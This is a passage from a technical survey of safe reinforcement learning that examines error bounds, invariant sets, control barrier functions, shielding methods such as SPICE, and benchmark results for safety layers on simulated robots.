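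There is also an algorithm for sets of actions with gaps, as when a car can merge either well before or well after another vehicle. It first explores only close to the known safe action, until the estimated safe set is stable. In a simulated merging task, it never broke the lane-keeping constraint, however long this first phase lasted.

### Why learned features break the proof

Dalal and colleagues' network learns its features from the same records used to fit its final weights, so the features depend on the noise in those records. The ellipsoid proof, however, requires the features to be fixed before the noise appears.

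For example, suppose the signal is pure noise, so the true weight of every feature is zero, and an engineer chooses the best-fitting of 1,000 unrelated features. A 95% confidence interval that ignores this selection will almost certainly exclude zero for the chosen feature, because about 50 of the 1,000 intervals do so by chance. Training a network also selects features by how well they fit, but from a far larger set.

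Splitting the records solves part of the problem. The engineer trains the network on one half, freezes everything except its last layer, and fits that layer to the other half. This fixes the features before the second half's noise can affect them. But the true effect must still be an exact weighted sum of these features, and a network trained on finite data only approximates it. The approximation error needs a separate bound, which the ellipsoid doesn't provide.

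### Gaussian processes and ActSafe

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every input. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. The engineer has to know the kernel but no longer needs a finite list of features. If the true function belongs to the space of functions that the kernel defines, and its norm in that space (a measure of complexity) is at most a known number B, then with probability 1 − δ

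|true value − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a)

for all inputs, where β depends on B and δ. The right side can serve as ε. The weak point is B, because a finite set of records can't rule out a sharp bump between them. If B is too small, the guarantee fails without any warning from the fit.

A Gaussian process can still be linear in the action. If the drift and each sensitivity have their own kernel over states, the predicted mean is b(s) + g(s)ᵀa, with coefficients that vary smoothly with the state. This model suits the safety layer better than a fixed list of features does, although the uncertainty term again makes the boundary curved.

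*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of bound to a model of the whole system. It assumes that the dynamics and the cost function can change only at limited rates, that the noise is normally distributed, and that at least one safe policy is known. ActSafe keeps a set of plausible models and accepts a policy if its expected cost is within budget under the worst of them, or if it is close enough to an already accepted policy. It first runs the accepted policy whose predictions are most uncertain, because new data there enlarge the safe set fastest. Later it switches to maximising reward.

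Methods that deliberately search for information have an advantage over a safety layer. According to As and colleagues, a safety layer may keep an agent safe while making it explore arbitrarily badly, because nothing directs the agent to the data that would let it be less cautious.

The ActSafe theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected total cost within the budget. This limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of each step. Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve this, because Gaussian noise has a small chance of pushing the system into almost any state.

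The theorem also gives a number of episodes after which the policy is close to the best reachable one. This number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the mean predictions did. For tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, a version the theorem does not cover. They collected initial data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. Violations still occurred after that, but were much rarer than with other methods.

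### Distance to the nearest record

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose the model's error changes by at most K per unit of distance between state-action pairs, and the system has no noise. If a logged record with error e lies within distance r of the present state and the executed action, the error there is at most

e + Kr

With e = 0.005, K = 0.5 and r = 0.05, this gives ε = 0.03.

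This bound doesn't require linearity, so it can handle contact. In the earlier example, a robot finger 2 millimetres from a glass had only made moves of up to 2 millimetres, and the model predicted that the glass would never move. Physically, the glass can't move farther than the finger, so K = 1 millimetre per millimetre. For a 5-millimetre move, the nearest recorded move is 3 millimetres shorter, so the bound allows for the glass moving 3 millimetres, which is how far it actually moves.

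Proofs for control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations use the same argument. The function must satisfy its safety condition with some margin at every sample, and the samples must be close enough together that the margin can't fall below zero between them.

The number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and every point must have a record within 0.05 in each variable, each variable needs ten evenly spaced values. A system with three state variables and one action then needs 10,000 records, while the chiller plant with 50 measurements and 12 controls would need 10⁶². Real machines visit only a small part of this space, but a guarantee based on records from that part covers only that part.

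The error's Lipschitz constant is also hard to obtain. The steepest slope between logged records gives only a lower estimate. The error's constant also depends on the network's, and Dalal and colleagues point out that a neural network may not have a reasonable one. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but three layers with a factor of 5 each already give 125, which would make ε useless at most distances.

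### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets ε from held-out errors without assuming anything about the model. The engineer sets aside n records before training, computes how far the model underestimates the signal in each, and sorts these errors from lowest to highest. For a failure rate δ, ε is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 records and δ = 0.05, ε is the 95th error.

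The method works if the new step is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error then has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. For δ = 0.001, the engineer needs at least 999 held-out records. With 999, ε is the largest error among them.

This probability is an average over all steps. If 5% of the steps lie near the limit, the bound could fail on all of them and still hold on 95% of steps overall.

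A safety layer also breaks exchangeability. The held-out actions came from operators or a random policy, while new actions come from a policy that changes as it learns and a layer that moves them to the predicted limit. For the cart with gentle logged accelerations, conformal prediction would give an ε below 0.00045, although the error under full braking is 0.005. The margin that Kushwaha and Biron took from held-out errors has the same weakness.

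In principle, the engineer can correct for the change by giving more weight to records that resemble the new steps. The right weights depend on how likely each action was under the old policy, information that Dalal and colleagues wanted to do without. Weighting cannot help if the old policy never took the action. Another variant raises the margin after each failure and lowers it after each success. This controls the long-run failure rate even if the policy changes, but the margin rises only after a failure has occurred.

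### Ensemble spread

Many practical systems train several networks and use the spread of their predictions as ε. No theorem connects this spread to the true error, because the networks are trained on the same data and often make the same mistakes. In the example with the glass, every linear model fitted to the short moves would predict no movement, so the spread would be zero even though the error would be 3 millimetres.

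The ensemble version of ActSafe uses its networks as the set of plausible models. The original proof requires this set to contain the true system, and a handful of trained networks almost certainly doesn't. CAPSULE's margin also lacks such a proof.

The spread is still useful as a warning of sparse data. An engineer can also scale it until it covers 95% of the held-out errors. This is a form of conformal prediction, which again requires new steps to be exchangeable with the old ones.

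### When the logs are all there is

If the model never changes after training, ε doesn't change either, so the layer can certify only actions that the logs already cover. In the example with two action components, if the predicted signal is 0.05 below the limit, the ellipsoid allows a move of up to 0.4 from the typical logged action in the poorly covered direction. An agent that refits its model could make that move, measure the result and then certify a larger one. With a fixed model, the largest move the layer can certify at that margin stays at 0.4.

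*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies learners that start from old records and then collect their own, and it still uses ellipsoids of this kind. The ellipsoids let an engineer pool both kinds of data, provided the noise averages to zero whatever action was taken.

Operators' logs can violate this condition. In the earlier server-room example, leaving the load out of the features makes its effect part of the noise, which is then correlated with the action. More records then shrink the ellipsoid around a sensitivity with the wrong sign. If the load is included, the ellipsoid stays wide in the direction the logs can't resolve, so the layer correctly avoids relying on the estimate.

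If the ellipsoid is wide, it may be that no action meets the lowered limit, and the layer then needs an action that is safe for some other reason. Amani and colleagues suggest using the action a company's current strategy would take. The logs also cover this action best, although being safe in one state doesn't prove that it will be safe in another.

### The first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose the signal will be 1.03 at the next step if the agent does nothing, and the limit is 1. The action a lies between −1 and 1, and the agent knows that the sensitivity is either +0.1 or −0.1 but not which. If it is +0.1, the agent must choose a ≤ −0.3. If it is −0.1, the agent must choose a ≥ 0.3. No action is safe in both cases, and if the agent chooses at random, its chance of a safe first step is 50% or less in at least one of them. A better learning algorithm can't change this, since the agent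 has not yet observed anything.

Shi and colleagues therefore say that any algorithm that must satisfy such constraints from the first episode needs a known safe starting set. This knowledge can take several forms. The sign of the sensitivity would be enough here if its size is known. Amani and colleagues' 2019 bandit work used only a bound on the length of the unknown weights. If doing nothing leaves the signal 0.02 below its limit and the sensitivity vector has a length of at most 0.1, any action of length up to 0.2 is safe. But this requires doing nothing to be safe, which isn't true of a cart rolling towards a wall.

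Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study an agent that has safe actions available but doesn't know any of them. They measure total violation by adding up the amounts by which the agent exceeds the limit, without letting safe steps cancel unsafe ones. They prove that, in the worst case, this total grows at least in proportion to √(HK) over K episodes of H steps. Their algorithm comes close to this minimum by trying potentially unsafe actions early to learn quickly which ones to avoid. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total violation is roughly ten times as large, which may be acceptable for discomfort in an office but not for collisions.

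## From one safe step to a safe run

A valid bound on one step does not make a whole run safe. A safe step can lead to a state in which no action is safe. For example, the cart at x = 0.95 with a speed of 0.6 cannot stop before the end of its track. A small chance of failure at each step also adds up to a large one over thousands of steps.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each step stays within the limit with probability 0.999, whatever happened before it. The probability of 1,000 safe steps in a row is then 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 steps are safe, each step's probability of failure can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001.

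This multiplication is valid only if each step is safe with probability 0.999 given everything that came before. Conformal prediction guarantees 0.999 only on average over steps, so we have to use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the per-step failure probabilities. Here that sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound is uninformative. The failures could all fall in 0.1% of runs, leaving the other 99.9% with none, or they could be spread evenly so that every run has one.

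With a confidence ellipsoid or a Gaussian process bound, the risk doesn't grow with the number of steps, because it depends on a single event, whether the estimated model is close enough to the true one. If the bound holds with probability 0.99, that probability is the same for a run of ten steps or ten million.

The risk from random disturbances still accumulates with every step. If the disturbances have a known maximum, ε can include it. In the earlier example of normally distributed noise, a margin of 0.023 limited the risk of a single step to 1%. Limiting the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1% takes a margin of 0.043. The margin grows slowly with the number of steps, but it relies on the normal distribution being accurate for very rare disturbances, and the logs contain few or no examples of these.

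### Invariant sets and the induction proof

An invariant set S contains only states within the limit, and from each of them some allowed action keeps the system in S. A safety layer needs slightly more than this, because it has to find such an action with an imperfect model. Three conditions are enough:

1. The run starts in S.
2. In every state in S, at least one allowed action passes the layer's test, including its margin for error.
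3. An action that passes the test in a state in S always leads to another state in S.

The proof is by induction. The first state is in S by condition 1. If the state at step t is in S, then by condition 2 the layer can find an action that passes, and by condition 3 this action leads to a state in S. Every state of the run is therefore in S, and so within the limit.

If S contains all states with c(s) ≤ C, condition 3 is the one-step guarantee that an action with a predicted signal of at most C − ε keeps the true signal at or below C. The cart with the braking-distance signal also meets condition 2, because full braking always lowers the predicted signal by 0.005, which equals ε, so the cart can run forever without passing the end of the track. With position as the signal, condition 2 fails at x = 0.95 and a speed of 0.6.

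If the error bound holds for all steps at once with probability 1 − δ, the whole run is safe with at least that probability. But training Dalal and colleagues' layer doesn't check condition 2. Whether the condition holds depends on the signal, the actuators' range and the fitted model, so the designer has to establish it separately.

When the equations of motion are known, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can compute the largest invariant set. Yin and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, a cart with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, a cart and pole with four needs 100 million, and a hopping robot with 11 needs 10²².

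### One linear constraint per step

A control barrier function turns the induction into a test on each action. Let h(s) = C − c(s), the remaining distance to the limit. The test is

h(s') ≥ (1 − α)h(s)

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h(s) is zero or positive, so is h(s'), and the same holds at every later step. Substituting the linear constraint model and its error bound gives one linear constraint on the action:

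b(s) + g(s)ᵀa + ε ≤ α(C − c(s))

With α = 1, this is the 2018 layer with a drift term and a margin. A smaller α makes the signal approach its limit more gradually. For the cart at a signal of 0.98 and a speed of 0.6, α = 1 allows accelerations up to −0.69, and α = 0.2 only up to −0.94.

The function h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an allowed action that passes the test. This is condition 2 again, so writing down the inequality doesn't prove that it holds. For the cart's braking-distance signal, full braking passes the test for every α.

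Slack weakens the result. Suppose the layer may relax the test by up to ξ at each step, so that h(s') ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ξ. The induction now works only for the larger set of states with h(s) ≥ −ξ/α, because

(1 − α)(−ξ/α) − ξ = −ξ/α

The signal can therefore exceed its limit by up to ξ/α. With α = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01, it can exceed the limit by 0.1 over many steps, ten times the slack of any single step. With α = 1, the excess is at most 0.01. A designer who chooses a small α for caution also lets repeated slack build up to a larger violation.

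Narava and colleagues define this larger set for CAPSULE and state that the system stays in it. But their program sets the slack at each step and only penalises its size, so ξ is not fixed and the violation has no known limit. CAPSULE's uncertainty margin can also fail at any step, and the chance of failure accumulates over a run.

### When the sensitivity is uncertain

Condition 2 can also fail because the logs contain too little variation. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, worked out when this happens. They start from an inaccurate physical model and learn its error with a Gaussian process whose mean is linear in the action. The safety test then becomes

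b(s) + g(s)ᵀa + βσ(s, a) ≤ α(C − c(s))

Here b and g are estimates, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, which grows with the size of the action. (Their version uses continuous time, but the reasoning is the same.) A larger correction lowers the predicted signal and makes the prediction less certain. If the uncertainty grows faster than the signal falls, a larger correction makes the test harder to pass.

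The earlier example with 100 records had two action components, each with a sensitivity of 0.03. The standard error was 0.002 for the component that had varied widely and 0.02 for the one that had barely varied. With β = 3, moving the first component by one unit lowers the predicted signal by 0.03 and adds 0.006 of uncertainty, a guaranteed reduction of 0.024. Moving the second by one unit also lowers the predicted signal by 0.03 but adds 0.06 of uncertainty, so the guaranteed bound rises by 0.03. If the machine had only the second control, no correction of any size would pass. Making that control usable would take just over 400 records with the same variation.

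With several components, the layer needs one direction in which the estimated effect exceeds β times its standard error. Castañeda and colleagues test for such a direction with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is negative exactly when one exists. The corresponding eigenvector gives the direction of a safe correction. If no such direction exists, the test can still be feasible, but only if little or no correction is needed. The data therefore only have to be good in one useful direction, which is a weaker requirement than persistent excitation.

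The proof allows actions of any size, so a machine with limited actuators needs a further check that the required correction is within range. The theoretical β is also very large. For 189 records and 95% confidence, it is above 400 even if the formula's term for the information in the data is as low as 1, so the estimated effect would have to exceed 400 standard errors. With β = 2 or 3, the layer finds safe actions much sooner, but without the theorem's guarantee.

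The researchers tested the method on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 metres per second, following another travelling at 14. The gap in metres had to be at least 1.8 times the car's speed. The physical model assumed half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance, and a controller that relied on it broke the limit after about seven seconds. The researchers added the data from this failed run to the Gaussian process and repeated the drive, stopping each time no action passed the test. In these later runs, this always happened before the car became unsafe. The region with safe actions grew with each run, and after seven runs and 189 records, the car completed the drive safely and almost matched a controller with the true model.

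In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) collect the missing data before the car urgently needs it. They monitor the eigenvalue throughout the drive. Records of acceleration alone contain little information about the brakes, so when the eigenvalue gets close to zero, the car brakes briefly, records the response and updates the model, even if the car in front is still far away.

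In simulation without prior data, this kept the car safe. A version that updated its model regularly but never tested the brakes ran out of provably safe actions when it came close to the other car. With informative prior data, the car didn't need to test its brakes. The theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, based on an error bound that covers all states, actions and updates at once. The theorem assumes that the barrier function is valid for the true system, that a safe direction is known at the start, and that the action directly affects the barrier's rate of change.

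Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) also collect data when uncertainty grows too large, and they account for what happens between a digital controller's updates. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers signals that respond to the action only after a delay caused by inertia.

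A safety layer with a fixed model can't run such tests while it operates, but its designer can compute the eigenvalue beforehand in the logged states near the limit and add excitation wherever the eigenvalue isn't negative.

### Looking several steps ahead

If no invariant set is available, the layer can check that a safe sequence of actions exists for the next H steps. The cart example shows how long this horizon has to be. The cart is at x = 0.82 with a speed of 0.6, the signal is its position, and the model is exact. Only full braking can stop it in time. The table gives the largest first acceleration that leaves a safe sequence within the horizon.

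| Horizon in steps | Largest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −0.43 |
| 5 | −0.89 |
| 6 | −1 |

With a five-step horizon, the layer lets the cart brake slightly too weakly. At the next step, no safe sequence exists, and the cart overshoots by about 0.006. The horizon has to be at least as long as the cart takes to stop, which is six steps at this speed and ten at the top speed of 1.

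Longer horizons require a more accurate model. If the predicted speed can be wrong by 0.01 at each step, and position adds up the speeds, the position error can reach 0.01 after five steps and 0.045 after ten. The layer must subtract this error from the limit, so over a long horizon it can rule out every action even when a safe one exists.

### SPICE

SPICE, by Anderson and colleagues, learns a model of the whole state and uses it to predict five steps ahead. It alternates between 10 episodes on the real system, where the shield corrects the policy's actions, and 70 in the learned model, where the policy trains without risk. The first batch of real episodes has no protection because no model exists yet.

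At each step, SPICE replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state x and the proposed action u:

next state = Ax + Bu + k + Δ

Here A and B are matrices and k is a constant vector. The error Δ is unknown, but each of its components lies between −ε and ε.

SPICE then takes the requirement that every future state be safe and works backwards from the last step of the horizon. It replaces the last state with the formula above, using the worst possible Δ, which leaves a condition on the state before it and one more action. Repeating this removes all the future states and leaves linear inequalities in the planned actions. Computer scientists call such a condition a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition now that guarantees the desired result later. Among the plans that satisfy the inequalities, a quadratic program finds the one whose first action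 is closest to the policy's proposal.

The paper illustrates this with a car at a speed of 0.9 under a speed limit of 1. An acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, plus an error of up to 0.01 either way. Looking two steps ahead gives two conditions:

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

The first requires a₀ ≤ 0.9, and the second requires a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the paper gives 0.8 as the corrected action. This is right only if the car can't brake. If a₁ can be negative, the car can accelerate at 0.9 and then brake at 0.1, so the nearest safe action is 0.9. A one-step check would also give 0.9, because the car can correct its speed in one step. Looking ahead helps with signals such as position, which the car can't correct so quickly.

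Obstacles make the safe region non-convex. SPICE divides the region into overlapping convex pieces and requires each plan to stay within one piece for the whole horizon. This restriction excludes some safe plans, but it keeps the number of quadratic programs small, since SPICE solves only one per piece.

### What the SPICE theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 assumes that, for every state and action, the model's error exceeds ε with probability less than δ_M. It also assumes that the linear approximation, with its error term, covers the model's predictions for every state the system could reach within the horizon. The state after i steps is then safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i. This follows because an action that satisfies the inequalities leads to a safe state if the error stays within ε, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ_M at each step, and the proof multiplies these probabilities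 over the i steps.

The theorem in the paper's main text starts from any safe state. The appendix also assumes that the inequalities have a solution at every step. This is condition 2, which the paper therefore doesn't prove, and which can fail with a five-step horizon, as in the cart example. The theorem also covers only the steps within one horizon.

A designer who wants all H steps to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ can work out the permitted model error from the theorem. It requires (1 − δ_M)^H ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore

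δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For δ = 0.01 and H = 5, the model may be wrong by more than ε in about 0.2% of cases. The paper gives a different formula, δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1), which doesn't follow from the theorem. It would allow the model to be that wrong in about 98% of cases, and the theorem would then guarantee five safe steps with a probability of about two in a billion.

### Where SPICE lost to a learned critic

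Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO, an algorithm that limits expected cost, and with a safety critic, a network trained to predict the long-term safety of an action. The critic's code wasn't available, so they built their own version, which rejects proposed actions until one looks safe. The table shows violations during training on eight tasks, starting with those where SPICE had the greatest advantage over the critic. No method had any violations on the other two tasks, a one-dimensional road with and without noise.

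| Task | SPICE | Safety critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Obstacle 2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |

The paper reports that the critic had 3.77 times as many violations as SPICE, a geometric mean over the eight tasks that had any violations. Two of those tasks, the mountain car and the first obstacle task, account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.09.

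The critic had fewer violations in cruise control, car racing and the second obstacle task. Besides the short horizon, Anderson and colleagues suspect that the linear approximation was too inaccurate.

In the experiments, a one-step horizon was usually not very safe, because the system easily reached states with no safe action. Longer horizons steadily reduced violations in the first obstacle task. But in cruise control, the mountain car and the 2D noisy road, very long horizons increased violations. The accumulated model error left the quadratic program without a solution, so control passed to a simple backup controller, which could not always keep the system safe.

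### Ending the plan in a safe place

A predictive safety filter also plans several steps ahead, but each plan must end in an invariant set, where a known backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. After the machine carries out the first action of an N-action plan, the remaining N − 1 actions followed by one backup action form another valid plan. So if the model is exact and the filter finds a plan at the first step, it can find one at every later step, even with a short horizon.

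The size of the final set affects how fast the cart can go. If its five-step plans must end at a standstill, the cart must be able to stop within the four steps after the first action. This limits it to a speed of 0.4, even on an empty track. If the plans may end in any state with x + v²/2 ≤ 1, the cart can use its full speed range.

When the model is uncertain, the filter has to account for possible errors throughout the plan. Goodall (2026) does this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, using a model learned during training. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the machine took the policy's action once and then followed a linear backup controller for N steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that grow with the model's uncertainty. If they all lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant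 set, the machine takes the policy's action. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and the shield doesn't search for the safe action closest to the policy's.

The safety proof shows by induction that, at every step, the backup can return the system to the invariant set within N steps with a failure probability of at most ε_t. This holds at the start because the run begins in the set. If the policy's action passes the check, it also holds at the next step. If the action fails the check, the backup continues the recovery that the previous check approved. The union bound then limits the probability of failure over the whole run to the sum of the ε_t. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with ε_t = 0.0001 is safe with probability at least 0.90. If ε_t shrinks quickly enough over time, the sum stays finite even for an endless run.

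Checking a failure rate of 0.0001 by simulation would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries per action for 99% confidence, so Goodall calculates the ellipsoids directly. This requires the predicted states to be close to normally distributed. In statistical tests of normality, the predictions for the cart with a pole mostly passed, but those for the first obstacle task failed at 13 of 21 steps. The deviations were small, but small deviations matter most when estimating the probability of rare events.

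The ellipsoids are also too small to support the stated bound when a check covers several limits over many steps. Goodall sets their size from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives the right probability for a single flat limit at a single step. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of this size contains only about 99.2% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%.

The theorem also assumes smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model, and a backup controller that keeps the system in its invariant set under every disturbance. The backup controller and the set must exist before training starts, so the method requires considerable knowledge of the system even though it treats the dynamics as unknown. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall obtained the backup controller by linearising the simulator itself.

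At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten tasks. On the mountain car it earned a return of 91, compared with 85 and 81 for two shields that knew the exact dynamics. When the pole-balancing cart also had to reach a target speed, it earned 31, compared with 43 and 65 for the same two shields. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated, so the guarantee doesn't cover the period when a learning agent is most dangerous. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps and the learned policy never acted. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the small invariant set around the robot's balanced posture.

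### A certificate for a learned filter

Yin and colleagues keep the quadratic program of a predictive filter but learn its constraints by reinforcement learning, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary corrections. The learned constraints no longer come from a model of the machine, so they have to verify safety afterwards. To certify safety, they check whether any safe state and proposed action could make the filter output an action that takes the system out of a chosen safe set. They replace the filter's quadratic program with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which makes this check a single optimisation problem. If the worst case still ends inside the set, the set is invariant and the induction proof applies.

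The problem is non-convex and hard to solve exactly, but a standard relaxation gives a conservative answer. The certificate also requires the true system to be linear with known matrices, although the training method was designed to work without that knowledge. The search skips any state where the learned quadratic program has no solution, because the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions have no solution there either. A separate check must therefore show that the program is feasible throughout the set.

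The experiments measured violations but did not compute the certificate. The researchers added noise to a controller's commands and ran 100 episodes for each setting. At the highest noise level, a cart balancing a pole was outside its limits on 85% of steps without a filter, on 10% with an ordinary neural network as the filter, and on none with the learned quadratic program. The conventional predictive filter failed because its program became infeasible. In a tracking task with less noise, violations occurred on 68% of steps with that filter and on 23% without a filter.

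Yin and colleagues attribute these failures to the conventional filter's short horizon and small corrections, which can lead the system into states from which it can't recover. That explains the failures on the cart with the pole, where the filter used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. But the filter also became infeasible on a double integrator, for which its linear model was exact. A filter that starts with a valid plan and requires every plan to end in a truly invariant set can't become infeasible there, so either some runs started in states without a valid plan or the final set was not invariant.

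The certificate could also use matrices fitted to logged data, but it would then prove safety only for the fitted system. Proving safety for the real machine would require the predicted next state to stay inside the set by a margin at least as large as a bound on the model's error, and that bound would have to hold for every action the filter might choose.

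## Testing a safety layer and reading the published results

The proofs in the last two sections need error bounds that few learned models have, so most of the evidence for safety layers comes from experiments. The 2018 layer had no violations in four simple simulated tasks, but in later benchmarks with more complex robots it often helped little and sometimes made violations worse. The layer also had different signals, logs and margins in those benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell why it failed.

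### The 2018 experiments

Dalal and colleagues ran four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent set a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumped to a random position every two seconds. Each episode lasted up to 30 seconds. The reward was 1 when the ball was exactly on the target and fell to 0 at a distance of about 0.32. In the other two tasks, the agent used thrusters to steer a ship. The ship moved between two parallel walls in Spaceship-Corridor and inside a diamond of four walls in Spaceship-Arena. In both, the agent earned 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing otherwise. Crossing the boundary ended the episode in all four tasks.

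The researchers trained DDPG agents in three ways: without protection, with the safety layer, and with reward shaping, which penalised the agent for coming too close to a boundary. The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and used the best one for each task. They ran each version 10 times with different random seeds. After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

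With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every width. The best width differed from task to task, with no trend that would help a designer choose one. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any run of any task.

The agents with the layer also learned faster. On Ball-1D, all three versions reached a reasonable return, but the one with the layer reached it first and ended with the highest return. On Ball-3D, unprotected DDPG succeeded only in its better runs. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, and reward shaping led to strongly negative returns.

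The task design explains much of this speed-up. Every crash sent the ship back to a starting position far from the target, so an unprotected agent rarely got close enough to earn any reward. A layer that prevents crashes gives the agent more time to find the target. The targets were also well away from the walls, so the corrections seldom blocked useful actions.

Other layers have slowed learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ATACOM, which restricts a robot to motions compatible with its constraints, slowed learning most in the first training epochs. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) found that the benefit of training with the layer depends on the amount of training. The researchers tested each approach in 108 drone flights, covering six unfamiliar mazes, six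 starting states per maze and three training seeds. With the smallest training set, policies trained with the layer reached the goal in 102 flights, compared with 60 when the layer was added after training. With more training, policies that had the layer added afterwards reached the goal more often than those trained with it.

### What the zero covers

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations, but they counted only evaluation episodes. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions during training, and researchers usually switch this noise off for evaluation. If Dalal and colleagues did so, their count leaves out the episodes with the most erratic actions. Narava and colleagues also counted CAPSULE's violations only in evaluation episodes.

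The violation count also excludes data collection, which used 1,000 random-action episodes per task. Each episode stopped at the first violation, so there could have been up to 1,000 violations per task. On a real machine, these would be the first violations to occur. The unprotected and reward-shaping agents had no such data to learn from in advance, so the comparison somewhat favours the safety layer.

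The ball and the ship could also enter their margins without it counting as a violation. The number of such entries would have shown how often the layer came close to failing.

### What a clean record can prove

If each episode independently has a violation with probability p, the probability that N episodes have none is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after N episodes without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

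For example, 100 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. Showing that fewer than one episode in 10,000 has a violation takes about 30,000 episodes without one. One violation in N episodes raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

If the policy changes during the test, the rule bounds only the average violation rate. An average of 3/N over N episodes means three expected violations, and all three could fall in the first hundred episodes, when the policy is least predictable.

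Episodes that share a safety model are also not independent evidence about how the logs and the fitting affect safety. Dalal and colleagues fitted the model once per task, so the 10 runs of a task apparently shared it. These runs show little about how often a new set of logs would produce a faulty layer. For that question, N is the number of separately collected sets of logs. Even 10 sets without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of 26%. (The rule gives 30%, because its approximation is rough for small N.)

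### GUARD

*GUARD*, a benchmark released in 2023 and revised in 2024, tested the layer on a much wider range of robots. Its results cover 45 tasks, in which nine robots reach goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area while avoiding eight hazardous zones. All the methods extend TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The layer's rivals include the Lagrangian method, which penalises cost and raises the penalty while the cost exceeds its target.

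The table shows the average cost per episode at the end of training when the robots had to reach a goal among stationary hazards. The last column compares the reward earned with the safety layer to the reward earned by unconstrained TRPO.

| Robot | Cost, unconstrained | Cost with safety layer | Cost, Lagrangian | Reward kept with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.68 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 56% |
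| Three-joint arm | 23.86 | 0.48 | 2.14 | 21% |
| Swimmer | 11.41 | 4.45 | 4.32 | 29% |
| Point robot | 7.46 | 3.52 | 2.50 | 73% |
| Six-joint arm | 15.01 | 14.18 | 6.88 | 48% |
| Hopper | 7.35 | 8.94 | 6.43 | 80% |
| Humanoid | 8.23 | 10.15 | 7.68 | 78% |
| Walker | 9.81 | 12.74 | 3.37 | 71% |
| Ant | 7.97 | 45.98 | 2.80 | 41% |

The layer worked well for the drone and the three-joint arm, lowering their costs in every kind of task. But in one task it made the four-legged ant almost six times as unsafe as it was with no protection, and the ant's cost also rose in three of its four other tasks. The layer's final cost was higher than unconstrained TRPO's in 15 of the 45 tasks.

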